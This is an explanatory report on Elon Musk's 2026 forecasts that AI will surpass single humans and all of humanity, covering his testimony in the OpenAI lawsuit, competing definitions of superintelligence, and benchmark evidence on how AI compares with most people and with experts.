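# Elon Musk's 2026 forecast that AI will exceed all of humanity's intellect within five years

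## What Musk said in court in April 2026

In 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, forecast more than once that artificial intelligence would exceed the intelligence of all humanity within about five years. The forecast circulates with a second claim, that AI already outperforms most people. That April, Musk also testified about the pace of AI as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to reports of his testimony, he made a narrower forecast that AI might match or surpass any single human being as soon as 2027. People easily confuse the two forecasts, although AI would have to advance much further to exceed all of humanity.

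### The lawsuit

Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, as a nonprofit laboratory to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. He was its main early funder. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, the new nonprofit announced that he had committed as much as $1 billion. He gave far less. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts the amount at $38 million, while Delouya and Gold's *Elon Musk testifies in a case*, for CNN, reports his own count of at least $44 million.

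By 2017 the founders had realized that advanced AI would cost more than a nonprofit could raise. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, describes how Musk then sought majority control and tried to become chief executive. He lost the struggle and left in 2018. A year later OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and took $1 billion from Microsoft, whose returns were capped. Microsoft later invested another $10 billion. In 2023 Musk started his own for-profit AI company, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and now belongs to SpaceX.

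Musk sued in 2024. Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* lists his claims as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, with Microsoft as a co-defendant accused of aiding and abetting the breach. He wanted OpenAI to return to a nonprofit structure, Altman and Brockman to leave its board, and the defendants to pay a sum that press reports put at $130 billion or $150 billion. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that his lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury a museum may run a profitable gift shop to support itself, but the shop may not "loot the museum and sell the Picassos". According to Molo, Musk realized only in late 2022, when word spread of Microsoft's larger investment, that the nonprofit had been looted.

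William Savitt, who represented OpenAI, answered that nobody had promised Musk a nonprofit forever, that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his own control, and that he had waited to sue until he owned a competitor. On 18 May 2026, the advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, after less than two hours of deliberation according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed the claims the same day. The finding has no bearing on whether Musk's views about AI are right.

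### AGI, superintelligence and three thresholds

OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human across most mental work. Definitions vary, even in coverage of this trial. Fortune (2026) described AGI as a "better-than-human form of AI", while Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, required only that the AI be at least as capable as people at a wide variety of things. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every mental task.

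Neither term settles which humans the machine has to beat, and Musk's various statements differ on exactly that. Three thresholds keep them apart.

- The **most-people threshold** is the point at which AI does better than the majority of people on a stated set of tasks.
- The **single-human threshold** is the point at which AI is at least as capable as any one person, however able, in every field.
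- The **all-humanity threshold** is the point at which AI exceeds the intellectual capacity of all living people taken together.

There can be wide gaps between outperforming most people, outperforming the best individual experts, and outperforming humanity as a whole. An AI system might write better than most adults but worse than a good novelist. Another might equal the best mathematician, surgeon and trial lawyer individually, yet accomplish less than billions of people with different knowledge do together.

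### The testimony of 28 April

Musk took the stand shortly after noon on 28 April and testified for about an hour and a half that day, questioned by Molo. He began with his life story, including early jobs as a lumberjack and a restaurant server. Wang (2026), who covered the session for the television station ABC7 in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, noted that Musk turned to AI about thirty minutes in.

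The live posts of Robertson (2026), an editor at The Verge, have the fullest wording of what came next. Musk first said that computers and chatbots had come "to the point where they feel almost human". He then defined AGI as the stage at which AI "becomes as smart as any human — arguably smarter than any human", and said that "we are getting close to that point". His "guess" was that AI would be "probably as smart as any human as soon as next year", meaning 2027.

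Musk's definition of AGI is more demanding than the usual one. "Any human" includes the best physicist alive as well as the average office worker, so his AGI is at or near the single-human threshold, depending on whether he meant every field or some general measure of intelligence. A listener could fairly take the sentence as a prediction for 2027 or as a statement that 2027 is possible, because "probably" suggests that he thought the event more likely than not, while "as soon as" normally introduces the earliest possible date.

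Musk then compared developing AI to raising a "very smart child", according to the Associated Press account published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). He said that parents lose control of such a child once it is an adult, but that they can teach it good values first, among them honesty and integrity. The comparison was his answer to his old worry about what happens once computers become much smarter than humans. It presupposes that they will, but includes no timeline.

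Musk's most widely reported remark was that AI "could kill us all", but the reports disagree about when he held that view. Robertson reports that he was recalling the 1990s, when he believed that AI might cure diseases and make everyone prosperous or might kill everyone. Courthouse News also reports it as something he thought "at the time", but places it alongside his quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page, which Roytburg dates to 2015. Delouya and Gold present it as his current opinion of the technology, as does the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026). The discrepancy hardly matters for understanding his present attitude, because he also told the jury that he has "extreme concerns" about AI and wants a future like *Star Trek* rather than *The Terminator*. In all of these accounts, Musk describes a possible outcome without giving a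 probability or a year.

Musk cited his quarrel with Page to explain why OpenAI exists. He said Page had called him a "speciesist" for putting the survival of humans ahead of digital minds. Musk said he had concluded that Google, then the leader in AI research, needed a counterweight. He added that he had tried to warn President Obama about AI years before it seemed alarming.

The reporters also differ on the central sentence. The Associated Press has Musk expecting AI to be "smarter than any human" as soon as next year, while Robertson quotes him as saying "as smart as any human". Wang's account supports the Associated Press version. Her post opens with a sentence almost identical to the agency's, so the two accounts are not fully independent, but she also gives a longer quotation, with an ellipsis in the middle, in which AI will "probably be smarter than any human". The wording matters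 because a machine that equals the ablest person has reached the single-human threshold, while one smarter than every person has passed it, by a margin that Musk left open, and has started toward superintelligence.

Musk probably used both phrases within a few seconds. In Robertson's account, his definition of AGI includes "as smart as" followed immediately by "smarter than", and a reporter typing quickly could attach either to the date that followed. Reporters also differed on other quotations from that afternoon. Robertson has Musk saying that in 2026 AI is "scary smart", while Wang has "very smart" for what is evidently the same remark. Courthouse News described his delivery as monotone and noted that the court reporter had to ask him to repeat a phrase about SpaceX. The official transcript, under docket number 4:24-cv-04722 in the Northern District of California, could settle the wording.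 "Next year" is well supported because it appears in every version, but which of the two phrases Musk applied to that date remains unresolved until someone checks the transcript.

### Where the five-year forecast comes from

None of these accounts has Musk telling the jury that AI will surpass all of humanity within five years, or saying that it already outperforms most people. His remark about chatbots that feel almost human comes closest to the second claim, but it describes how they seem to a user and doesn't compare them with most people on any task.

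The five-year forecast comes from well-attested statements outside court. *The View from Here*, an Air Mail article about the trial, places it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, three months before the testimony. Musk repeated it in July, almost three months after the testimony, in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava covered that interview in *Elon Musk* (2026).

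Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, a Reuters report, says Musk testified for more than seven hours over three days. Newspapers printed only a small part of that, so he could have mentioned five years in a part that nobody quoted. This is unlikely, because several reporters treated his one-year forecast as news, and a prediction that AI would soon exceed all of humanity's intellect would have been bigger news. The judge had also restricted talk of AI's dangers by the third day, which left less room for such a prediction later on.

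If an account places the five-year claim in the courtroom, the more plausible explanation is that it merges separate occasions. Miami Herald's *Elon Musk's 4 court words just changed the AI debate*, a syndicated article from 30 April, shows how this could happen. It took "could kill us all" from social media clips and an Indian news report, then cited Musk's statement at Davos that AI could surpass all human intelligence around 2030, and said that what had changed in Oakland was the venue. The article does not place the Davos forecast in his testimony, but a hurried reader could easily think it does.

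The phrase "human intelligence" adds to the confusion because it can mean the intelligence of one person or of everyone. The Washington Examiner wrote in April that Musk thought the day when AI could surpass human intelligence was approaching fast. In July, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) used the same phrase for his later forecast. Readers of both articles can't tell from the phrase alone that in court Musk was talking about AI surpassing a single human, and in the interview about AI surpassing all of humanity.

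The deadline also depends on the source. Five years from Davos ends in January 2031, or somewhat earlier if "around 2030" is the better rendering, and five years from the interview ends in July 2031. The forecast Musk made under oath has a much earlier deadline, 2027, and a lower threshold, so it could come true without proving the larger claim.

### The judge's limits on talk of AI risk

Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to hear more about the dangers of AI than it did. Piedmont Exedra reports that on 30 April, before the jury came in, the two sides argued over what Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and Musk's expert witness, could say. Gonzalez Rogers had already barred Russell from giving an opinion on the likelihood of a catastrophe or of human extinction. Molo had still prepared a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event, and when OpenAI objected, he argued that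 the earlier ruling covered only numerical estimates. The judge disagreed and ruled out any discussion of such an event. When Molo insisted that the risk was real, she replied, "I believe that you believe that."

Her main reason was relevance. The jury had to consider whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether the defendants had breached it and whether he had sued in time, and none of those questions depended on whether AI will destroy humanity. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes her as saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," and adding that another federal court might hold that trial one day. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off* reports a blunter version: "We're not going to talk about extinction in this case."

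The judge also doubted that Musk's side was well placed to raise the subject. She pointed out that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks his lawyers described, and that some people did not want to put humanity's future in his hands. Molo thought it ironic that OpenAI, which professes to care about safety, was trying to keep the jury from hearing about the risk, and the judge found it equally ironic that his client was developing the same technology.

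Some discussion of AI was unavoidable in the case because the founders had set up OpenAI to build AGI safely, and Musk testified that the for-profit arm was supposed to cease to exist once AGI was "figured out". The jury therefore heard his views on the technology as an explanation of why he had founded and funded the laboratory. That explanation required only that he had held those views, whether or not they were correct.

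Savitt had little to gain from disputing when AGI would arrive, which helps to explain why nobody challenges the forecast in published accounts of the cross-examination. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he did not dispute Musk's fears about AGI but argued that Musk cared at least as much about profit. He asked about a 2018 term sheet, caps on investors' returns and Musk's own for-profit companies. No report mentions a lawyer asking Musk what "as smart as any human" would look like in practice, or how he had arrived at 2027.

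### What the oath adds

The Miami Herald article argues that a warning under penalty of perjury "lands differently" from one in a keynote speech. The argument has some merit for statements of fact. A witness who testifies that he signed a document on a certain day knows whether he did, opposing lawyers can produce the document, and a deliberate lie is a crime. But on 28 April 2026 nobody could know what AI would be able to do in 2027, so the oath could only require Musk to say what he believed. Perjury requires a witness to say something he does not believe to be true, so a sincere guess that proves wrong is not perjury, and Musk called his forecast a guess.

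The oath gives some reason to think Musk believed his prediction. He owns an AI company and so has motives to talk up the technology, but testifying under oath makes it riskier to say what he does not believe. The added risk is small, because it would be very hard to prove that he privately doubted the prediction. A nearby date for AGI also suited his lawyers' argument about the stakes of the case.

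Another moment in his testimony shows that Musk can sincerely state a view and later change it. Russell Cohen, Microsoft's lawyer, had Musk acknowledge earlier testimony that he was "literal" and "said what he meant". Cohen then produced a September 2020 post in which Musk had written that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, which suggested that he had known of his grievance too long before suing. Musk replied that he had meant it when he wrote it, but that Altman had later reassured him. He may likewise revise his forecast for 2027 without having lied. If that year ends with no machine as smart as any human, his testimony will be evidence of how well he predicts AI, regardless of the oath.

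## What "smarter than all of humanity" could mean

Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes in July 2026 that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years", in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). The word "sum" suggests that each person has an amount of intelligence and that these amounts can be added up, but nobody has a unit for doing so. Fortune (2024) had already described OpenAI's notion of superintelligence as AI "more intelligent than all humans put together", and objected that such comparisons are problematic without an accepted definition of intelligence.

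The phrase has at least four readings. One measures AI in human-equivalent workers, each being the amount of running AI that does as much mental work as one person working full time.

| Reading | What would count as meeting it |
|---|---|
| Individual | AI does better than every individual person at every task |
| Total-work | AI does more mental work than all people do, measured in human-equivalent workers |
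| Collective | AI does better than the best that people achieve together through science, firms and states |
| Computation | AI hardware performs more computation than all human brains |

### Better than every individual

The individual reading lies just past the single-human threshold, because AI would have to beat the ablest person in each field, not just match them. The best-known scale for such comparisons is in *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It ranks systems by performance and generality. An Emerging system equals or somewhat surpasses an unskilled human. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and an Exceptional system the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only adults who have the relevant skill,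 so an AI that writes English is compared with fluent, literate people. The scale classes a system as narrow if it performs a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and as general if it performs a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

A general system's rating depends on the level it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on a few. The chess program Stockfish is rated Superhuman, but only within chess. In September 2023 ChatGPT could write short essays at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging overall because it was weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics. Their top level for general systems, which they equate with superintelligence, is close to the individual reading. It is easier to reach than that reading because a system can fall short on some tasks and physical work doesn't count.

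Measurement is hardest at the top of the scale. A modest sample of nurses is enough to estimate the 50th percentile of nursing skill, but it is unlikely to include the best nurse in the world. Most occupations lack anything like the ratings and championships that identify the strongest chess player. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further and that no institution has a fixed procedure for revising the levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider two values too few for generality and propose five. Google DeepMind's own follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), tries to give such judgments a firmer empirical basis with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

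The DeepMind scale measures an AI system against individual people, so a system could reach the top level without outperforming a laboratory or a company.

### More work than everyone

The total-work reading compares amounts of mental work. Suppose a company runs ten billion copies of an AI with the ability of an average office worker. The world has a little over eight billion people, many of them children or retired, so the copies would do more mental work than humanity, even though none of them would be better at tax law than a good tax lawyer. Something similar happened long ago in arithmetic. Musk reminded Beddoes that "computer" used to be a job title and that people once filled skyscrapers doing sums such as the interest on bank balances. Machines now do far more arithmetic than all those people ever could, but people don't conclude from this alone that machines are smarter than humanity.

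The opposite case is also possible. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that narrowly beats every living person at every task but needs so much hardware that only a thousand copies can run, each doing the work of ten top experts. The system meets the individual reading. But together the copies do the work of only ten thousand experts, which is several hundred thousand times too little for the total-work reading. They could also lose to a research field with thirty thousand good scientists, so the system fails the collective reading too.

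The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and they help explain why these cases differ. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current thinking system across many broad fields, according to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, which takes its definition from the book. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, according to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*.

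Speed and numbers both increase the total work done, and quality matters most for the individual reading. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, adds that a collective superintelligence is especially good at tasks with parts that can run in parallel, and that adding intellects or organizing them better can improve it. The ten billion artificial office workers are numerous, but they would need very good organization to become a collective superintelligence.

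The line between speed and quality is slightly blurred. Bostrom writes in a note that humans can solve any computable problem, because they can carry out a computer's steps by hand. *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a discussion of his book, asks whether a quality superintelligence is then just a radically faster human. The distinction still holds in practice, because no person can do a calculation that would take them a billion years.

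### Better than people working together

A second group at Google DeepMind defines superintelligence in a way close to the collective reading. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require a system to outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. They measure a collective by the best result that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of the ideal size. A system that beats such a collective at a task therefore also beats every individual at it.

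To make the standard more concrete, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They compare such groups in size to an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. A superintelligence would reliably outperform these groups and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time.

That is a high standard, but exceeding all of humanity is a higher one, because humanity runs thousands of fields and corporations at once. A system that could work on only a few problems at a time might beat any research field on whichever problems it took up and still do less total work than people do.

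### The objection that intelligence does not add up

Suppose a thousand average chess players take on one grandmaster and choose each move by vote. In a difficult position, say 10 percent of them see the best move, 40 percent prefer a natural-looking move that loses a piece, and the rest scatter their votes. The losing move gets about 400 votes and the best move about 100. With a hundred thousand players, the split is about 40,000 to 10,000, so a larger crowd only makes the mistake more certain. The players learned from similar books and games, so they overlook the same things.

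Voting does help when the right answer is also the most popular one. If each player independently had a 60 percent chance of choosing the better of two moves, a majority of the thousand would almost never be wrong. The crowd would probably beat the grandmaster on a general-knowledge quiz, since almost every question would have somebody who knew the answer, and the wrong guesses would be split among different answers. Mistakes matter more in a chess game, because a strong opponent can win if the crowd makes only one or two bad moves out of forty. How much a thousand people add to one person depends on the task and on how they combine their answers.

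The most ambitious attempt to put intelligence on a single scale leads to the same conclusion. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which may be a program, a person or anything else that observes and acts.
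- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, that sends the agent observations and rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
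- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

An agent scores high by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score very low because it can only play chess.

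This score is a weighted average of performance, so adding up the scores of different people makes little sense. No environment gives more than 1 in reward and the weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. If the average person scored one billionth, the scores of eight billion people would add up to 8, which no machine could exceed. Even random behavior might score a billionth, because some environments give rewards regardless of what the agent does.

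*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result about groups. If a lottery picks one agent from a group to handle a whole task, the group's score on any measure of the Legg-Hutter type is the average of its members' scores, weighted by their chances of selection. For example, two agents that score 0.2 and 0.6, with equal chances of selection, give 0.4. The theorem does not apply to members who cooperate. To score a cooperating group, one has to treat it as a single agent, as in the collective reading.

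Nobody can calculate that score for humanity or anyone else, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would do in complex environments, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might compare well. The weights rest on Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that rule as a basis for defining intelligence.

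### What groups do accumulate

The chess vote is an unusually poor way to organize a thousand people. They could instead divide the labor, with some studying openings, others studying endgames, and others checking every proposed move for blunders. They could also look things up. An average player with a good opening book can play the first dozen moves about as well as a grandmaster, because generations of stronger players have already worked those moves out.

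A real game in 1999 came close to this arrangement. Kasparov played against a "World" team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move after young masters made recommendations and members argued over the analysis online. Kasparov needed 62 moves and four months to win, and the team played far better than its average member could have.

Deep Blue is an even better example, because none of the engineers who built it could have beaten Kasparov at chess. They made a machine that did by drawing on a company's money, decades of published computer science and advice from grandmasters. Much of what humanity can do depends on combining people's resources and knowledge like this. No single person could make a modern computer chip from raw materials, yet firms, universities, courts and markets allow people who have never met to make billions of them. Institutions also outlast their members, so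 each generation starts with most of what the last one learned.

Psychologists have tried to measure how much organization matters in small groups. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiation. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others. In the first of the two studies, a single statistical factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation between groups, much as general intelligence does for individuals. This factor also predicted how well groups later played checkers against a computer. It correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups did better when their members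 were good at reading emotions and took more equal turns in conversation, and when the group included more women.

Other researchers have disputed the finding. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. They found no support for the effects of turn-taking or the share of women. Also in 2017, Credé and Howardson reanalyzed the data and found little support for a general factor. Riedl and colleagues (2021), a team that included Woolley, pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found the factor again and concluded that how a group collaborates matters more than how skilled its members are.

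The later pooled analysis makes it more likely than not that organization has some effect of its own, though the size of that effect is uncertain. None of these experiments comes close to measuring humanity's intelligence, because the groups were tiny, worked for a few hours and had no libraries, budgets or laws. The factor ranks groups against each other but doesn't measure any group's total intelligence.

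Bostrom, by contrast, points out that isolated hunter-gatherer bands have impressive skills without belonging to any giant network of minds. He takes this as evidence that human achievement owes a great deal to the individual brain. If he is right, a large enough advantage in the quality of each artificial mind might make up for weaker institutions. But hunter-gatherers did not build particle accelerators, so the brain alone can't account for everything the collective reading covers.

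### Whether people who use AI count

Deep Blue also shows why it is hard to say what belongs in humanity's total. If the total includes everything people can do with their tools, and AI is one of those tools, AI may never exceed it, because people could do anything an AI can do by asking the AI. Genewein and colleagues describe an extreme version of this, in which humans could meet any challenge by first inventing a superintelligence and then giving it the problem.

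They avoid the problem by giving their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010, since ten years would not be long enough for a group with that technology to build a superintelligence first. The drawback is that the opponent has to be hypothetical, because no such group exists. A cutoff of 2026 would give people today's AI and make the standard considerably harder to meet.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, "human obsolescence", under which AI is superintelligent when it performs virtually as well alone as it does working with a large group of people. This definition has the advantage of letting the people in the comparison use AI. They reject it, partly because it could be misread as meaning that people are no longer needed. Even if people could add nothing to the system's thinking, they would still have to direct it toward results they find worthwhile.

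The total-work reading is hard to apply because people and AI often produce work together. When an engineer spends an hour directing an AI that writes a week's worth of code, that week could count as human work, AI work or a mixture of the two. As more people work this way, whether AI has exceeded humanity will depend increasingly on how such work is counted.

### What Musk seems to have meant

Musk told Beddoes, "Roughly five years is my guess," and immediately added that "there really won't be anything that AI can't do better than humans", apart perhaps from being human. Later in the interview he said that AI will do "any job better than any person can do that job". He compared this to the chess program Stockfish, which he said could easily beat Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, even on a small computer. He expected AI to reach that level in writing software and then in everything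 else.

These remarks fit the individual reading best. Musk compares AI with any person at any job, and in the interview he never compares it with what science, companies or governments achieve collectively. The word "sum" points toward the total-work reading, but he said "so" before claiming that AI would do everything better, as if that followed from exceeding the sum. It would not follow from a greater total of work, because ten billion artificial office workers could outproduce humanity while remaining worse than thousands of human specialists. The computation reading gets slight support from his remark that leadership in digital intelligence comes down to how many chips and how much electricity a country has, but he was discussing China's prospects and did not mention brains.

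The Hungarian newspaper Népszava gives a fuller definition, which probably came from the journalist rather than Musk. According to its summary, Musk meant all of humanity's intelligence, including knowledge, behavior, culture and anything else that belongs to the concept. That would favor the collective reading, since culture and most knowledge exist only among many people. But the summary doesn't quote Musk on this, and the full transcript contains nothing like it. Musk mentions culture in the interview when he recommends Iain Banks's Culture novels and when he talks about the integration of immigrants, but never as something that AI will surpass.

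The transcript is machine-generated, but its key sentences are reliable, because *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a separate transcript of a ten-minute excerpt, has them in almost the same words. The excerpt's opening chapter is titled "Will AI be smarter than all humans in five years?", which could again mean each human or all of them together. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* is closer to what he said. It says AI "may surpass the sum of all human intelligence".

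If the five-year forecast compares AI with individual humans, it is much closer to Musk's April testimony than it sounds. In court he expected AI to be at least as smart as any human as soon as 2027, and in July he expected it to do everything better than humans by about 2031. The later date leaves time for AI to catch up in its weakest fields and for robots to master physical jobs, which Musk described in the interview as a separate step.

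### What could be checked in 2031

The individual reading would be the easiest to test when the forecast falls due in July 2031. A single important task at which identifiable people still clearly do better than any AI would refute it. Nobody can check every task, so to confirm it, judges would need a long list of tasks chosen in advance, the best available human competitors and blind scoring. They would also have to decide beforehand whether to include physical tasks. Even if AI failed the test, the result would not strictly contradict Musk's forecast, because he said only that AI "may exceed" human intellect.

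Under the total-work reading, we could at best estimate whether AI had passed humanity. Companies could report how much AI they run, but converting that into human-equivalent workers requires judging how much of the output is useful and who deserves credit for work that people and AI do together. The estimate would be convincing only if it put AI far ahead or far behind. Under the computation reading, chip production is fairly easy to count, but estimates of how much computation a brain performs vary so widely that the result would depend on which one the judges adopted.

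Small versions of the collective reading are testable. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes comparing an AI with teams of experts on several families of tasks, under the same constraints. For each family $F_i$, the margin is:

$$m(F_i) = \frac{q_A(F_i) - q_H(F_i)}{\sigma_\Delta(F_i)}$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_H$ are the average quality of the AI's and the experts' work, and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard error of the difference between them. The AI wins a family if the margin is at least 2, which corresponds to roughly 95 percent confidence. If it averaged 80 points against the experts' 74 with a standard error of 2, its margin would be 3 and it would win. Under the proposal, an AI is superintelligent only if it wins every family and meets further conditions, such as sustained self-improvement.

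By 2031, a test like this could compare an AI with a good hospital team or engineering department, but not with the whole semiconductor industry or with tens of thousands of scientists working for a decade without modern AI.

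## Does AI already outperform most people?

When Musk testified in April 2026, AI already outperformed most people at written work that needs knowledge or reasoning, and its lead was wider in December. It almost certainly did not outperform most people at physical work in either month. Trained workers and leading experts are much harder to beat, and AI overtook them in some kinds of work only during those eight months.

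### Which people, and at which tasks

An AI that translates a Korean contract into English will outperform nearly all of a hundred adults picked at random from around the world, since few of them read Korean. It has to be good to compete with a hundred professional Korean translators, and superb to compete with the best of them. The most-people threshold compares AI with the random adults. The single-human threshold requires AI to match the best translator, as well as the best person in every other field.

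The choice of tasks matters just as much, because office work favors AI, while everyday tasks such as cooking dinner or getting a toddler into a coat favor people.

Researchers usually compare AI with trained people rather than random adults, because they already know that most adults can't do specialized tasks such as repairing a database. The evidence about most people is therefore indirect. If AI performs about as well as professionals at a job that most adults can't do at all, it outperforms most people at that job.

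### Exams and paid projects

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark that scores AI systems on a fixed set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model answered 8 percent correctly. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that this model, released in November 2026, scored 74.2 percent and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2 percent. Both had access to tools, which may account for part of the rise.

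Most adults would do very badly on this exam, so AI was ahead of them in both April and December. The comparison with experts is less clear. Nobody specializes in every subject on the exam, so probably no one could reach 74 percent alone. But a classicist might still beat the model on the classics questions, and the overall percentage wouldn't show that.

Most paid work, unlike an exam question, has no known answer. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, meaning models that can use software and work through many steps, on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent succeeds at a project if evaluators consider its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5 percent of the projects. By November 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded at 41.3 percent, about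 twice the rate of the next-best models in the company's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3 percent) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8 percent).

The best score in April 2026 was probably between 2.5 and 21 percent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both came out after July, and an older model is unlikely to have outscored them. AI therefore probably fell short of the hired professional on at least 79 percent of projects in April, and it still did so on nearly 60 percent in November.

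These failures are weak evidence of how AI compares with most people, because each project compares the AI with someone who does that kind of work for a living. An animator would probably fail at an architect's project, and a typical adult would fail at nearly all the projects. An agent that succeeds at 41 percent of such varied projects very likely outperforms most people at this kind of work, and perhaps any single person across the whole list. A client would still get better results by hiring a different specialist for each job. The April success rate of a few percent supports a weaker conclusion, since it is only slightly better than a typical adult's.

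Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a test closer to ordinary employment. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the October results as "not yet". In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of those new models, nor any of the four others tested, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although the two new models had the highest scores on Epoch's own index of general AI capability. Epoch's staff are trained researchers and designers, so AI can fail this test and still outperform most people.

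### Software tasks that take days

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by the length of the software tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and defines the task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. It then runs a model on more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that when a model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than the professionals.

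A model's performance is uneven on tasks near its time horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its list in May, reached at least 16 hours. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. It added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that, when tested with these,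 recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

METR's professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The typical adult could not complete a 12-hour programming task even in 12 days, so AI was far ahead of most people at software by April.

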